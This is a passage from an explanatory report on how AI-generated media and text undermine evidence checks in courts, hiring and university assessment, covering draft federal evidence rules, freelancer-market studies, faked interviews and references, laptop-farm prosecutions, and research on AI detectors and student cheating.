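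These powers work against a lawyer who makes the argument openly, but they do little about jurors who already distrust recordings after seeing hundreds of fakes on their phones. A judge can tell jurors to decide on the evidence in the case, though it is uncertain whether that instruction works on this kind of doubt.

*Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes in court and more accusations that real evidence is fake. Canada's evidence statute sets a low threshold for electronic documents, much like Rule 901(a). The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, issued guidance in 2026, but it can only advise judges and cannot change that threshold.

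### Why the committee has waited

In 2025 the committee chose not to release Rule 901(c) for public comment and instead kept the draft ready for quick use if problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In May 2026 it again held back, mainly because courts had seen few disputes and only 15 judges in the survey had reported one. It wanted to hear from technical experts first, including on whether the rule should cover all AI or only generative AI. Brinsa reports that the committee's chair called a year's delay reasonable for the sake of getting the rule right.

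There are good reasons to wait before adopting a new rule. Under a rule written for the fakes of 2023, judges might have looked for blurred faces and repeated expressions. They would have caught the *Mendones* video but been more likely to trust better fakes. A new rule would also give lawyers a new motion to file, and most of the recordings they challenged would probably be genuine.

But even after a federal evidence rule has been drafted, it normally has to go through public comment, several rounds of approval, the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress. On the usual timetable, a draft released for comment in August 2027 would take effect in December 2029. If the committee waits for clear evidence of harm before releasing a draft, courts will have to use the old rule for more than two years after that evidence appears.

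The committee heard from experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and did not believe that a scientific method of detecting them would exist in the future. Anderson also said that there is no universal check because each company uses its own watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-made material. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that the output of recent models takes little time or money to produce and that people can't distinguish it from authentic media.

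Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) focused on the companies' warning. The panel also included independent specialists, among them the image forensics researcher Hany Farid, the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian and James Horan of the standards agency NIST, as well as a forensic expert witness and a member of the federal defenders' staff.

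Brinsa points out that Anderson and Norder have both worked on systems for labelling AI-made media. They know the technology well, but they also have a professional interest in courts relying on a file's recorded history. Norder's claim about people fits the Florida State results. Anderson's claim is harder to support because it is a prediction about all future detectors. A detector that is right 90% of the time would be too unreliable to decide a case but could still give a judge a reason to ask for the original file.

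The meeting has not led to a rule. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the business-backed group Lawyers for Civil Justice, had described the meeting's purpose as deciding whether the AI rules were necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. For now, a federal judge who faces a suspected deepfake can apply Rule 901(a), exclude misleading evidence, and draw on whatever expert help the parties can pay for.

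### Evidence that is openly made by AI

The committee's other AI proposal, draft Rule 707, covers evidence that is openly presented as software output. A police employee might run a photograph through facial recognition software and tell the jury which name came up. The result is authentic because the software did produce it, but the software may have picked the wrong person. The employee can't explain how the software works, and a lawyer can't cross-examine it.

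A human expert who identified the same face would have to show that they had used sound methods and enough data. Draft Rule 707 would apply those requirements to AI output offered without an expert, so that a party couldn't avoid them by not calling one. The committee released it for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses. Some said there was no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that such evidence was already appearing in court, especially in criminal cases.

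The committee then revised the draft so that an expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. LCJ asks whether a jury could properly test such evidence at trial with no expert to question. The revision would need another round of public comment, which the committee decided in May not to begin.

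A rule about reliability doesn't cover every use of openly AI-made material. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in Arizona, and a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played an AI-generated video in which a likeness of Pelkey forgave Horcasitas. Wales had written the script, and everyone knew the video was artificial. The judge said "I loved that video" and imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years.

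*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that an Arizona appeals court ordered a new sentencing in 2026 after finding that the AI-generated video of Pelkey had made the procedure fundamentally unfair. The court contrasted the video with graveside photographs of a murdered police officer's children, which a different judge had seen in an earlier case. The photographs were close to the limit of what was acceptable, but they showed a real moment. Pelkey never spoke the words in the video, but the sentencing judge had described the forgiveness it expressed as genuine.

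Authentication would not have helped Horcasitas, because nobody had lied about where the video came from. Viewers can be moved by a face even when it is labeled as artificial. Wales told Gault that the judge had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, and that no jury ever saw it. The same judge will decide the new sentence, and Wales is prepared to read the script aloud instead of playing the video.

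## Job applications, interviews and reference calls

Employers mostly choose among strangers. They read what applicants write about themselves, interview the most promising ones and ask former colleagues about the finalists. An unqualified applicant used to need time, knowledge and at least one accomplice to fake all three. Researchers have measured AI's effect on written applications in some detail, but they know much less about its effect on interviews and references.

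### What employers paid for a tailored application

The best data come from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs, such as building a web page, and workers around the world reply with a price and a brief written proposal. Anaïs Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer there receives around 60 applications within a few minutes and has almost never worked with any of the applicants before. Galdin and Silbert obtained the site's records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024.

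To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about fit with the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post and understood its goal. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal that was at least 96% identical to another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. On a small sample, the difference between the model's grades and a human reader's was no larger than the difference between two human readers' grades.

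Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between proposals) improved a worker's chances as much as a $25.67 price cut. The jobs paid between $30 and $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same advantage was worth $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of a single point fell proportionally more, from about $9 to about $3. Even before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but not, as far as Galdin and Silbert could measure, for general polish.

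Employers had good reason to pay for tailored proposals. Workers spent under a minute and a half, on average, between opening a job post and applying, and when the same worker took longer, the proposal was better tailored. Workers who took longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Time spent still predicted good ratings in 2024, but employers can't see it, and the tailoring they can see no longer predicted time spent or good ratings. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

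### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT to estimate what would happen if written proposals told employers nothing. In the model, each worker chooses a price *b* and an amount of writing effort *e* to get the largest value of

p(b, e) × (b − c) − C(e, a)

where *p* is the chance of getting the job, *c* is the lowest pay the worker would accept and *C* is the burden of writing. Writing is less of a burden for workers with more ability, *a*, which is Spence's assumption.

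Nobody can observe *c* or *a* directly, but hiring records show how *p* changes with price and effort, so the researchers can infer both from each worker's choices. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker asks for $150 and has a 2% chance of getting the job, and that each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Asking for a dollar more would gain the worker 2 cents on average, but lose them 0.02% of their profit on the job. The gain and loss are equal if the profit is $100, so if $150 is the worker's best price, their lowest acceptable pay must be $50. Suppose also that another minute of writing would raise the chance by half a percentage point, which is worth 50 cents to this worker. If they stopped writing anyway, avoiding the extra minute must have been worth about 50 cents to them. In the model, workers who keep writing beyond that point are more able.

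Galdin and Silbert then simulated hiring without the proposals, leaving employers with only prices and visible facts such as country and reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The more able workers tended to need higher pay, and without a proposal they couldn't show why they were worth it. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because the lower pay made up for the weaker work.

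These are simulated outcomes, and nobody has observed a shift of this size on the real site. The simulation treats proposals as worthless, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also infers ability from the effort workers put into proposals, so an excellent programmer who hated writing them would count as weak. The link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that this assumption is right on average, but it doesn't confirm the 19% or 14% figures.

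### What employers did when the letters changed

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how the real market reacted when Freelancer.com launched its writing tool in April 2023. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, the number of distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, and applied it to 5.8 million applications sent between January and September that year. In the November 2026 version of their paper, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers relied more on workers' past jobs and reviews when deciding whom to contact, and the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%.

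Tailoring a letter also became less useful for workers who didn't use the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for letters written without it, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they seem to have become warier of tailored letters in general. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't detect. Employers who had recently hired on the site reacted more strongly than those who hadn't, perhaps because they remembered what applications used to look like.

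Yet the share of jobs filled, the share completed and pay all stayed about the same. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly replaced the letters. The steady share of jobs filled is compatible with the simulation, where it fell by only 1.5%. Most of the simulated damage was in who got the jobs, which the number of filled jobs doesn't measure. The steady completion rate is better evidence that quality held up, though a worker can complete a job without doing it well.

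The two teams disagree about how much a work history can replace. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible facts about workers, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. If so, employers who turned to reputation relied on a signal that was harder to fake but not very informative. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the launch, which is too short to settle the disagreement.

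### Two experiments with evaluators

Unlike researchers who use a site's records, Cowgill and colleagues knew how good each applicant was, because they recruited 343 writers who each had experience in one field but not in another. The job seekers among them, for example, knew either data science or management consulting. Everyone wrote pitches for both fields, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. About 800 people with experience of hiring or investing, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

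The 4% to 9% rise in errors reported in the first section depends on the measure. The share of estimates in the most accurate band fell from 22% to 19%, but the average squared error barely moved, from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance. The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose, because they were poor judges even without ChatGPT. Half of the pitches came from experts, so answering "50%" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, which is better than they managed. They did sense a problem, since they were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch, on top of $37, for outside evidence such as a background check. Among those who were hiring, the most common preference was an interview.

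In 2024, for *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities each write an application letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group had access to ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the groups. The ChatGPT group's letters earned slightly better grades, mostly for their opening and closing paragraphs, but the recruiters were not noticeably keener to interview the writers. ChatGPT did not improve motivation or clarity, which the recruiters cared about most. It removed more than a third of the grammatical errors, but its longer words made the letters harder to read.

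The study had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. The result may also be out of date already, because the students used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A current model that asked a student some questions about their plans would probably write a much better paragraph on motivation.

| Study | Setting | Effect on applications | Effect on selection |
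|---|---|---|---|
| Galdin and Silbert | Freelancer.com, 2021–24 | Much more tailored | Tailoring worth less to employers; weaker workers hired more often in simulation |
| Cui and colleagues | Freelancer.com, 2023 | More tailored, especially from weaker writers | Link with callbacks down 52%; no change in jobs filled |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Online experiment, 2023 | Better rated and more alike | Errors up 4–9% on some measures |
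| Abbas Nejad and colleagues | Dutch students and company recruiters, 2024 | Slightly better, especially from weaker writers | No detectable change in interviews |

All four teams found that AI made applications look better. The last three also found that it helped weaker applicants more on average, which narrows the gap employers were trying to detect. They differ on how much this harms selection, probably because the letters were not equally useful before AI. An employer on Freelancer.com had to choose among dozens of strangers with little other information about them, so a tailored proposal was useful. The Dutch recruiters also had a CV for each student, and the evaluators in Cowgill's experiment could never learn much from the pitches.

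Abbas Nejad and colleagues also showed letters from the first experiment to 401 other recruiters. Some had to guess which writers had used ChatGPT, and they were right 49% of the time. Recruiters who were told who had used it gave higher marks to strong letters written without ChatGPT and were more willing to interview their writers, although the experiment included only two such letters.

About half of the recruiters wanted to require applicants to disclose their use of AI. Since recruiters can't tell who is being truthful, such a rule would favor applicants who used AI and denied it.

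### Who is speaking in an interview

Interviewers could once assume that the person answering was the applicant and that the answers were their own, because both were hard to fake in person. A stand-in had to know the subject and look enough like the applicant that nobody would notice a different person on the first day of work. Video calls made impersonation easier before AI did, because a stand-in could take the interview for a remote job in which colleagues rarely saw the new employee.

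With AI, an applicant doesn't need a stand-in. Face-swapping software replaces the face in each frame of the video, and voice software replaces the voice, using methods like those that defeat banks' checks. The FBI warned in June 2022 that companies were seeing this in interviews for remote technical jobs. The signs it listed included lips that didn't match the words and coughs the interviewer could hear but not see. Those were flaws in early software, and newer fakes may not have them.

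Applicants can also appear as themselves and have a language model supply the answers. A program on the applicant's computer transcribes each question and sends it to the model. The answer appears within seconds in a window that screen sharing doesn't show, and the applicant reads it aloud. An interviewer may notice the applicant pausing or looking away, but people also do this when they are nervous or speaking a second language.

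Follow-up questions used to expose a memorised answer, but a model that is given the whole conversation can answer those too. Questions about the applicant's own past aren't much safer, because a model can invent a failed project and the lessons learned from it. These questions help more when the interviewer can check the details with someone who was there.

Applicants who use AI are not always cheating. A programmer who will use AI all day at work could reasonably use it in the interview, where the employer can see how they instruct it and whether they catch its mistakes. Secret help is a problem when the employer wants to test what the applicant understands unaided.

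### How common faked candidates are

The FBI's figure of $13 million for faked candidates in 2025 covers only the cases that employers noticed and reported. Larger numbers usually come from surveys, often by companies that sell identity checks. Many of these surveys ask managers whether they have ever met a fake candidate, which is a poor measure of how many candidates are fake. If one applicant in 1,000 were fake and each manager saw 1,000 applicants a year, about 63% of managers would meet at least one fake in that time. Most managers could therefore have met a fake candidate even if 99.9% of applicants were real. Managers may also wrongly suspect real candidates, and they can't report the fake ones who fooled them.

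In a 2025 survey of 3,000 job candidates by Gartner, a research firm that advises companies, 6% admitted to posing as someone else in an interview or having someone pose as them. Some candidates may have been too embarrassed to admit it, while others may have clicked carelessly, and even a small share of careless answers could account for much of the 6%. Gartner also predicted that one in four candidate profiles would be fake by 2028. Sellers of identity checks often quote that figure, but it is a forecast rather than a survey result.

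### Borrowed identities and laptops in Texas

The best-documented fake applicants are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at American companies to earn money for their government. KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one. The applicant used the stolen identity of a real American and a stock photograph altered with AI. Interviewers spoke to the applicant on four video calls and confirmed that the face matched the photograph. The background check found nothing wrong because it examined that American's record. KnowBe4 noticed the fraud only when the new employee's laptop started loading malicious software.

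The interviewers compared the face on the screen with a photograph, and the background check examined a name, but the applicant had supplied both. Neither check established that the name belonged to the person on the screen. An official who compared the face with a genuine identity document would have had a better chance of noticing the mismatch.

Much of the rest of such a scheme is physical. An employer sends a work laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A paid helper in the United States receives the laptop and keeps it online while the worker controls it from abroad, so the connection appears to come from an American address. A house with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

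In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced action against schemes that affected more than 70 American companies. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas the month before and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors charged 14 people and arrested two Americans, whom they accuse of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, writes that the Texas operation led to the discovery of the $3 million scheme, but according to Greig, the department did not respond when asked whether the charges and the searches were connected.

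The October charges are still allegations, but in an earlier case Christina Chapman pleaded guilty to running a laptop farm in Arizona. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said her scheme involved 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

The sums in the October case average about $43,000 per company, enough to pay for many failed applications. AI lowers the cost of those applications and can help a worker through an interview in a second language. But it can't receive a parcel in Texas, so the scheme depends on helpers who can, much as bank fraud depends on money mules.

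Better programming questions would not have stopped these schemes, because many of the workers could do the job. An employer can make the fraud harder by checking an identity document and handing over the laptop in person, or by having the delivery company check one. According to the Justice Department, the FBI published detailed advice for employers alongside the October charges.

### How to fake a referee

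An employer who asks for a reference assumes the referee exists, has seen the applicant's work and would hesitate to lie about it. But the applicant usually chooses the referee and supplies the phone number, which makes the check easy to defeat.

Suppose an applicant invents two years as a project manager at a small haulage firm. They list a supervisor with a friend's mobile number and an email address that resembles the firm's. When the recruiter calls, the friend confirms the dates, praises the applicant's calm under pressure and mentions a small weakness to sound sincere. The applicant supplied the name, the number and the story, so the call gives the recruiter no independent evidence that the applicant held the job.

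People have long faked references without AI by asking friends to pose as former managers, and some have paid for the service. AI helps applicants who have nobody to ask. With voice-changing software, an applicant can answer calls as Dana Reed and then as two other referees. A voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation, could take the calls from a script. AI can also write matching reference letters and put up a website for a firm that never existed.

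Cloning a real manager's voice would add little to a fake reference call, because the recruiter has usually never heard the manager speak. A voice detector would also be the wrong defence, because even a perfect one would miss a friend of the applicant posing as the manager.

The better check is to contact the employer through a number the applicant didn't supply. The recruiter finds the firm in a company register or another independent source, calls its main line and asks for Dana Reed or the personnel department. To pass this check, the applicant would need an accomplice inside the firm. If the recruiter follows the web link on the CV instead, the applicant may still control both the website and the contact details on it.

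A reference call mainly confirms facts. Many employers will give only a job title and dates, partly because they fear a lawsuit over a bad reference. A recruiter can use those details to expose an invented job, but not to judge the quality of the work. A genuine manager can also mislead, for example by praising someone they want to leave. An applicant who is still employed may not want their boss to know they are looking for another job.

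The rule works against honest people whose former employers are hard to reach. A small firm may have closed, a family that employed a carer has no switchboard to call, and refugees may get no answer from their former employers. Recruiters could accept other evidence, such as tax records or payslips, and confirm it with whoever issued it, since payslips are also easy to fake.

### Meeting applicants and trying out their work

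Interviewing in person stops applicants from using a faked video face and makes it much harder for them to get secret help. The employer can check an identity document, watch the applicant solve a problem and later confirm that the same person has turned up for work. The last check matters because an applicant could still send a stand-in to the interview, as people did before video calls.

Meeting every applicant would take too long, though, so interviews can't replace the letter. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* notes that firms sometimes sort through 250 or more candidates for one role. If an employer can meet only five of 250 and the applications no longer help it choose, the best candidate has a 2% chance of being among the five. A careful final round can catch an impostor, but it can't help a good applicant whom the employer has already rejected.

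Travel also takes applicants' time and money. It is hardest on people who live far away, care for a relative or have a disability that makes travel difficult, many of whom had benefited from remote hiring. An employer can help by paying for the journey and asking only finalists to travel. It could also have someone at a nearby office check the document and sit with the applicant while the interviewers join by video.

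A paid work trial tests applicants on work closer to the job itself. The employer pays a few finalists to do a real or realistic task for a day or two and judges the result. Galdin and Silbert recommend a version in which employers make more short exploratory hires and learn about ability on the job. A finalist working unsupervised at home could have a friend or an AI system do the task. Supervision prevents this, and the supervisor can still allow AI wherever employees could use it on the job.

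Trials don't establish who someone is. A skilled North Korean programmer using a false name might well produce the best work, so an employer also needs the identity check. Trials also suit some honest applicants better than others. Someone with a full-time job may have to use holiday to take part, and a foreign applicant may not be allowed to accept paid work yet. An unpaid trial would be worse, since only people who can afford to work for nothing could do it.

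### Work histories and people without one

Freelancer.com already has verified work histories in its own records of completed jobs and reviews. Elsewhere, an employer can confirm past jobs with the companies or with a payroll service that holds their records. Inventing such a history is much harder than writing a good letter, because other people had to pay for the work.

However, an applicant may be using someone else's history. Thieves who use a real American's identity also get that person's clean record, and a freelancer with good reviews can rent out their account. The more employers rely on histories, the more a stolen or rented one is worth, so employers also need to check that the applicant is the person who earned the history.

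Newcomers have no history to check. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of applicants had not yet won a job on the site, and they sent about a fifth of the applications. A good proposal had been one of their few ways to stand out. Without it, they can bid very low to win their first review, but that is harder for those who depend on the income. Cui and colleagues warn that the move towards reputation may favour established workers, and that employers hiring people for their first job may have even less to judge them by.

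Employers can also ask their own staff for recommendations, which are hard to fake because staff have a reputation to protect. But this favors applicants who already know someone at the company. A school leaver whose parents work in other trades, or a recent immigrant, may have nobody to ask.

Dropping written applications would also hurt experts from non-English-speaking countries, whom AI helped stand out in Cowgill's experiment. An employer could keep that benefit by asking for something it can check, such as a short account of a past project with a link to the result, and ignoring how well the applicant writes.

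Newcomers gain most from work trials, if they can get into one. An employer that uses work history to choose who gets a trial will shut them out again. It could instead fill one or two places at random from all applicants who meet the basic requirements. Most newcomers would still miss out, but the employer would get some evidence of how many good people its usual filter rejects.

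## Student essays and examinations

An applicant with no work history usually has grades or a degree to show instead, and students earn many of those grades on unsupervised work. A university that sets a take-home essay expects the student to read for several days, choose an argument and revise it, and treats a good essay as evidence that the student learned something. Employers never see the essay, but they treat the degree as evidence that the graduate can do demanding work.

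### What cheap text does to a degree

A student who had to explain why a treaty failed usually understood the failure better by the end, and could hardly have written a good explanation without understanding it. With AI, a student can submit a good explanation without having read about the treaty, so the essay is no longer evidence that the student did the work or knows the subject.

Students who use AI can still learn, especially if they face a supervised exam later. UMass Amherst describes a trial in an economics course where researchers encouraged 29 students to use AI, with guidance and mandatory disclosure, and barred 28 others from using it. Both groups sat the same exams, and their scores did not measurably differ. With so few students, the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

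AI also weakens the degree as a signal, in Spence's sense, if it makes passing much easier for weak students. Suppose coursework counts for 60% of a mark and a supervised exam for 40%, and a student would score 35 on both without help, which is a fail at most British universities. If AI raises the coursework mark to 65, the overall mark becomes 53, a lower second. The university could prevent this by requiring students to pass the exam as well as the course overall.

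Average grades have moved less than this example might suggest. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) discusses a study of about 36,000 students in Israel, which found that marks in courses based on take-home work rose by only 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 after ChatGPT appeared. The largest gains were near the 25th percentile, so weaker students moved closer to the rest. Even this small effect is uncertain, according to the paper, and it disappears in a stricter version of the analysis. However, steady grades are weak evidence that students still do their own work, since teachers who mark to an expected spread would produce them even if half the class had stopped.

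### Ghostwriters before AI

Before generative AI, students could buy essays from friends or from companies known as essay mills. If an essay cost £200 and a degree required 30 of them, a student would have to pay £6,000 to avoid writing any. The buyer also had to trust the seller, who could deliver bad work or threaten to tell the university. Students can now have AI write their essays for free, without involving another person.

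The Irish Examiner's *416 cases of students suspected of using AI to cheat* reports that the University of Galway identified 298 suspected cases of AI cheating, but only four suspected cases of bought work in 2024. The comparison is rough at best, because the two counts may cover different periods and a well-written bought essay is hard to spot.

### Whether markers notice

In the best-known test, at the University of Reading in summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues created 33 fake students and submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five psychology modules, alongside 1,134 from real students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Students took the exams at home, and each script contained either four short answers or a 1,500-word essay. The researchers left the AI's wording unchanged, and the markers didn't know about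 the test.

The markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI scripts and mentioned AI in only two of those, so 94% went unflagged. On average, the AI scripts scored about half a degree class higher than the real students' scripts. They scored lower than most students' scripts in the one final-year module, but the researchers submitted only three there. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, which makes the grade comparison less reliable but doesn't affect the 94% figure.

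Readers detect AI writing better when they are asked to look for it. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* found that experts in medicine and the humanities could identify ChatGPT's texts effectively, relying heavily on style. In an experiment reported in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), admissions officers at an American master's programme picked out the AI essay from a pair about 70% of the time. That is clearly better than guessing, but too unreliable for a university to punish anyone on that basis.

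Stylistic clues to AI use may also be fading. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), Mak and Walasek found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "pivotal", became much more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024. They became rarer again in 2025, possibly because students were hiding their use of AI.

A teacher can learn more by comparing supervised and unsupervised marks. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) describes a closed-book, take-home midterm that Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, set in spring 2026. The average was 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, and 40 of the 86 students scored 100. Serrano's graders found that dozens of scripts used the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT gave for a problem with a much simpler proof.

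Serrano then announced that the final would be in person. Of the 27 students who dropped the course, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. The remaining 59 averaged 48 on the final. A final can be harder than a midterm, and the averages don't identify who cheated, but it is hard to explain why so many top students left unless many of them had cheated. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) reports that other professors had also seen unusually high marks on take-home work.

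### What universities can prove

British universities proved nearly 7,000 cases of AI cheating in 2023–24, according to figures obtained by The Guardian and reported in NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). That was 5.1 cases per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. The Guardian's *Revealed* adds that ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 to 15.2, so some students may have switched from copying to AI. DESIblitz reports that members of the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, penalised more than 2,000 undergraduates for misusing AI in 2024–25, up from about 700 the year before.

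Proven cases greatly understate the use of AI text. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates and found that 94% had used AI to help with assessed work, most often to have a concept explained. Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into their work, up from 3% in the 2024 survey. The 2024 figure is equivalent to 30 students per 1,000, about six times the rate of proven cases for 2023–24. Some of those students may have had permission, and other students who used AI text may not have admitted it.

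The gap between proven and actual misuse of AI may be wider in schools. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), the official figures for England's main school exams, records 100 proven cases of AI plagiarism in summer 2025 among nearly 1.4 million students. Bauckham (2026), the chief regulator, told exam boards that teachers were worried about the real extent of misuse, and asked for more rigorous checks that coursework is the student's own. In vocational and technical qualifications, where students do more coursework, 320 of 420 plagiarism cases involved AI, according to FE Week (2026).

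### Why detectors can't restore the old check

Early AI detectors wrongly flagged the work of many honest students. In a 2023 study recounted in the essay newsletter The Slow Panic, Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native English writers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors classified 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native, the figure fell to 11.6%.

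Current detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that three commercial products wrongly flagged less than 3% of every type of human text tested, and that the best, Pangram, flagged almost none. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three products in June 2026. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on the abstracts of academic papers, including some polished by AI and others then disguised with a "humanizer", which is software for evading detectors.

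| Test | Text | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | Human essays by non-native writers | 61.3% on average |
| Epoch AI | Human writing from before 2022 | 0%, 0% and 4% |
| Epoch AI | AI text from a simple prompt | 99–100% |
| Epoch AI | AI text imitating a particular author | 82–90% |
| Karr and colleagues | Human abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | Human abstracts polished by AI | 38–80% |
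| Karr and colleagues | AI rewrites disguised by a humanizer | 4% or less |

None of the newer tests in the table used student essays. The closest evidence comes from Isley and colleagues, who ran a detector on essays from nearly 7,500 applications. The detector flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT, and the team found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. The bias that Liang's team found seems to have largely disappeared, at least from the better products.

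These low error rates all come from tests on writing that predates generative AI, the only writing certain to be human. People who read AI text every day may start to write like it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector flagged 6.6% of the text from students without AI access as AI-written. The paper suggests secret AI use, false alarms and natural resemblance to AI text as possible reasons, but nobody can tell from the essays alone which ones apply.

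The results in the rows on polishing and disguise are a bigger problem for universities. A student who wrote every argument and asked AI to improve the English may get the same flag as one who wrote nothing, while a student who pays for a humanizer may get none. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram held up against a different humanizer, so a university can't know how well its detector will work against whichever one its students use.

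### From a flag to an accusation

Even a fairly accurate detector produces false accusations when most students are honest. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 90% of them and 2% of the others. It flags 180 AI essays and 16 student-written ones, so about one accusation in 12 is false. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector would flag 18 of them and about 20 student-written ones, so just over half of the accusations would be false.

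The best detectors now seem to have false-positive rates below 2%. Epoch AI found no false flags in 495 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or roughly five of the 800 honest students in the first example. But at a 2% rate, a student who submitted 30 essays over a degree would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that mistakes a student's style for AI once is likely to do so again, so a second flag only weakly confirms the first.

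In an ordinary plagiarism case, a marker can put the essay next to the source it copied, and the student can see the evidence and answer it. An AI detector gives only a score, so the university needs further evidence, such as invented references, a draft history or a conversation in which the student can't explain the essay's argument.

Students may not have such evidence of their innocence. The Slow Panic describes a student who deleted her notes because nobody had told her to keep them. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, fear of being accused was among the most common reasons students gave for avoiding AI. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) examined the procedures of all 140 British universities and found that they rely increasingly on declarations, oral examinations and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. An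 admission is poor evidence if an anxious student makes it mainly to end the process.

### Supervised exams

Many universities are returning to supervised exams, where they can see who does the work. Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to put invigilators in every exam room, ending a 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes the student newspaper's finding that take-home exams there had declined for three semesters and that the economics department had moved to in-person finals only.

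Students can also cheat in exam halls. Phones and other devices featured in 44% of proven student malpractice cases in England's 2025 school exams. Smart glasses are harder to notice. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who called a New Zealand case the tip of the iceberg and said a ban would not solve the problem. Invigilators can still inspect students' glasses in an exam hall, a check that isn't possible when students work at home.

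Scarfe and colleagues point out that universities had moved exams online partly to save money and partly to include people who struggle to attend, such as those with mental health conditions or caring duties. Serrano chose the take-home midterm because some students were still too traumatised by a campus shooting to sit in a classroom. He has given up take-home exams permanently, so future students in that position will need individual arrangements. Handwritten exams also disadvantage people who find writing slow or painful. A locked-down laptop, extra time or a separate room can help them, but each takes staff and space.

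### Oral examinations and draft histories

In an oral examination, or viva, the teacher asks the student why they chose one source over another, or what would change their conclusion. A student who bought the essay or generated it with AI could still pass, but they would have to learn the material first.

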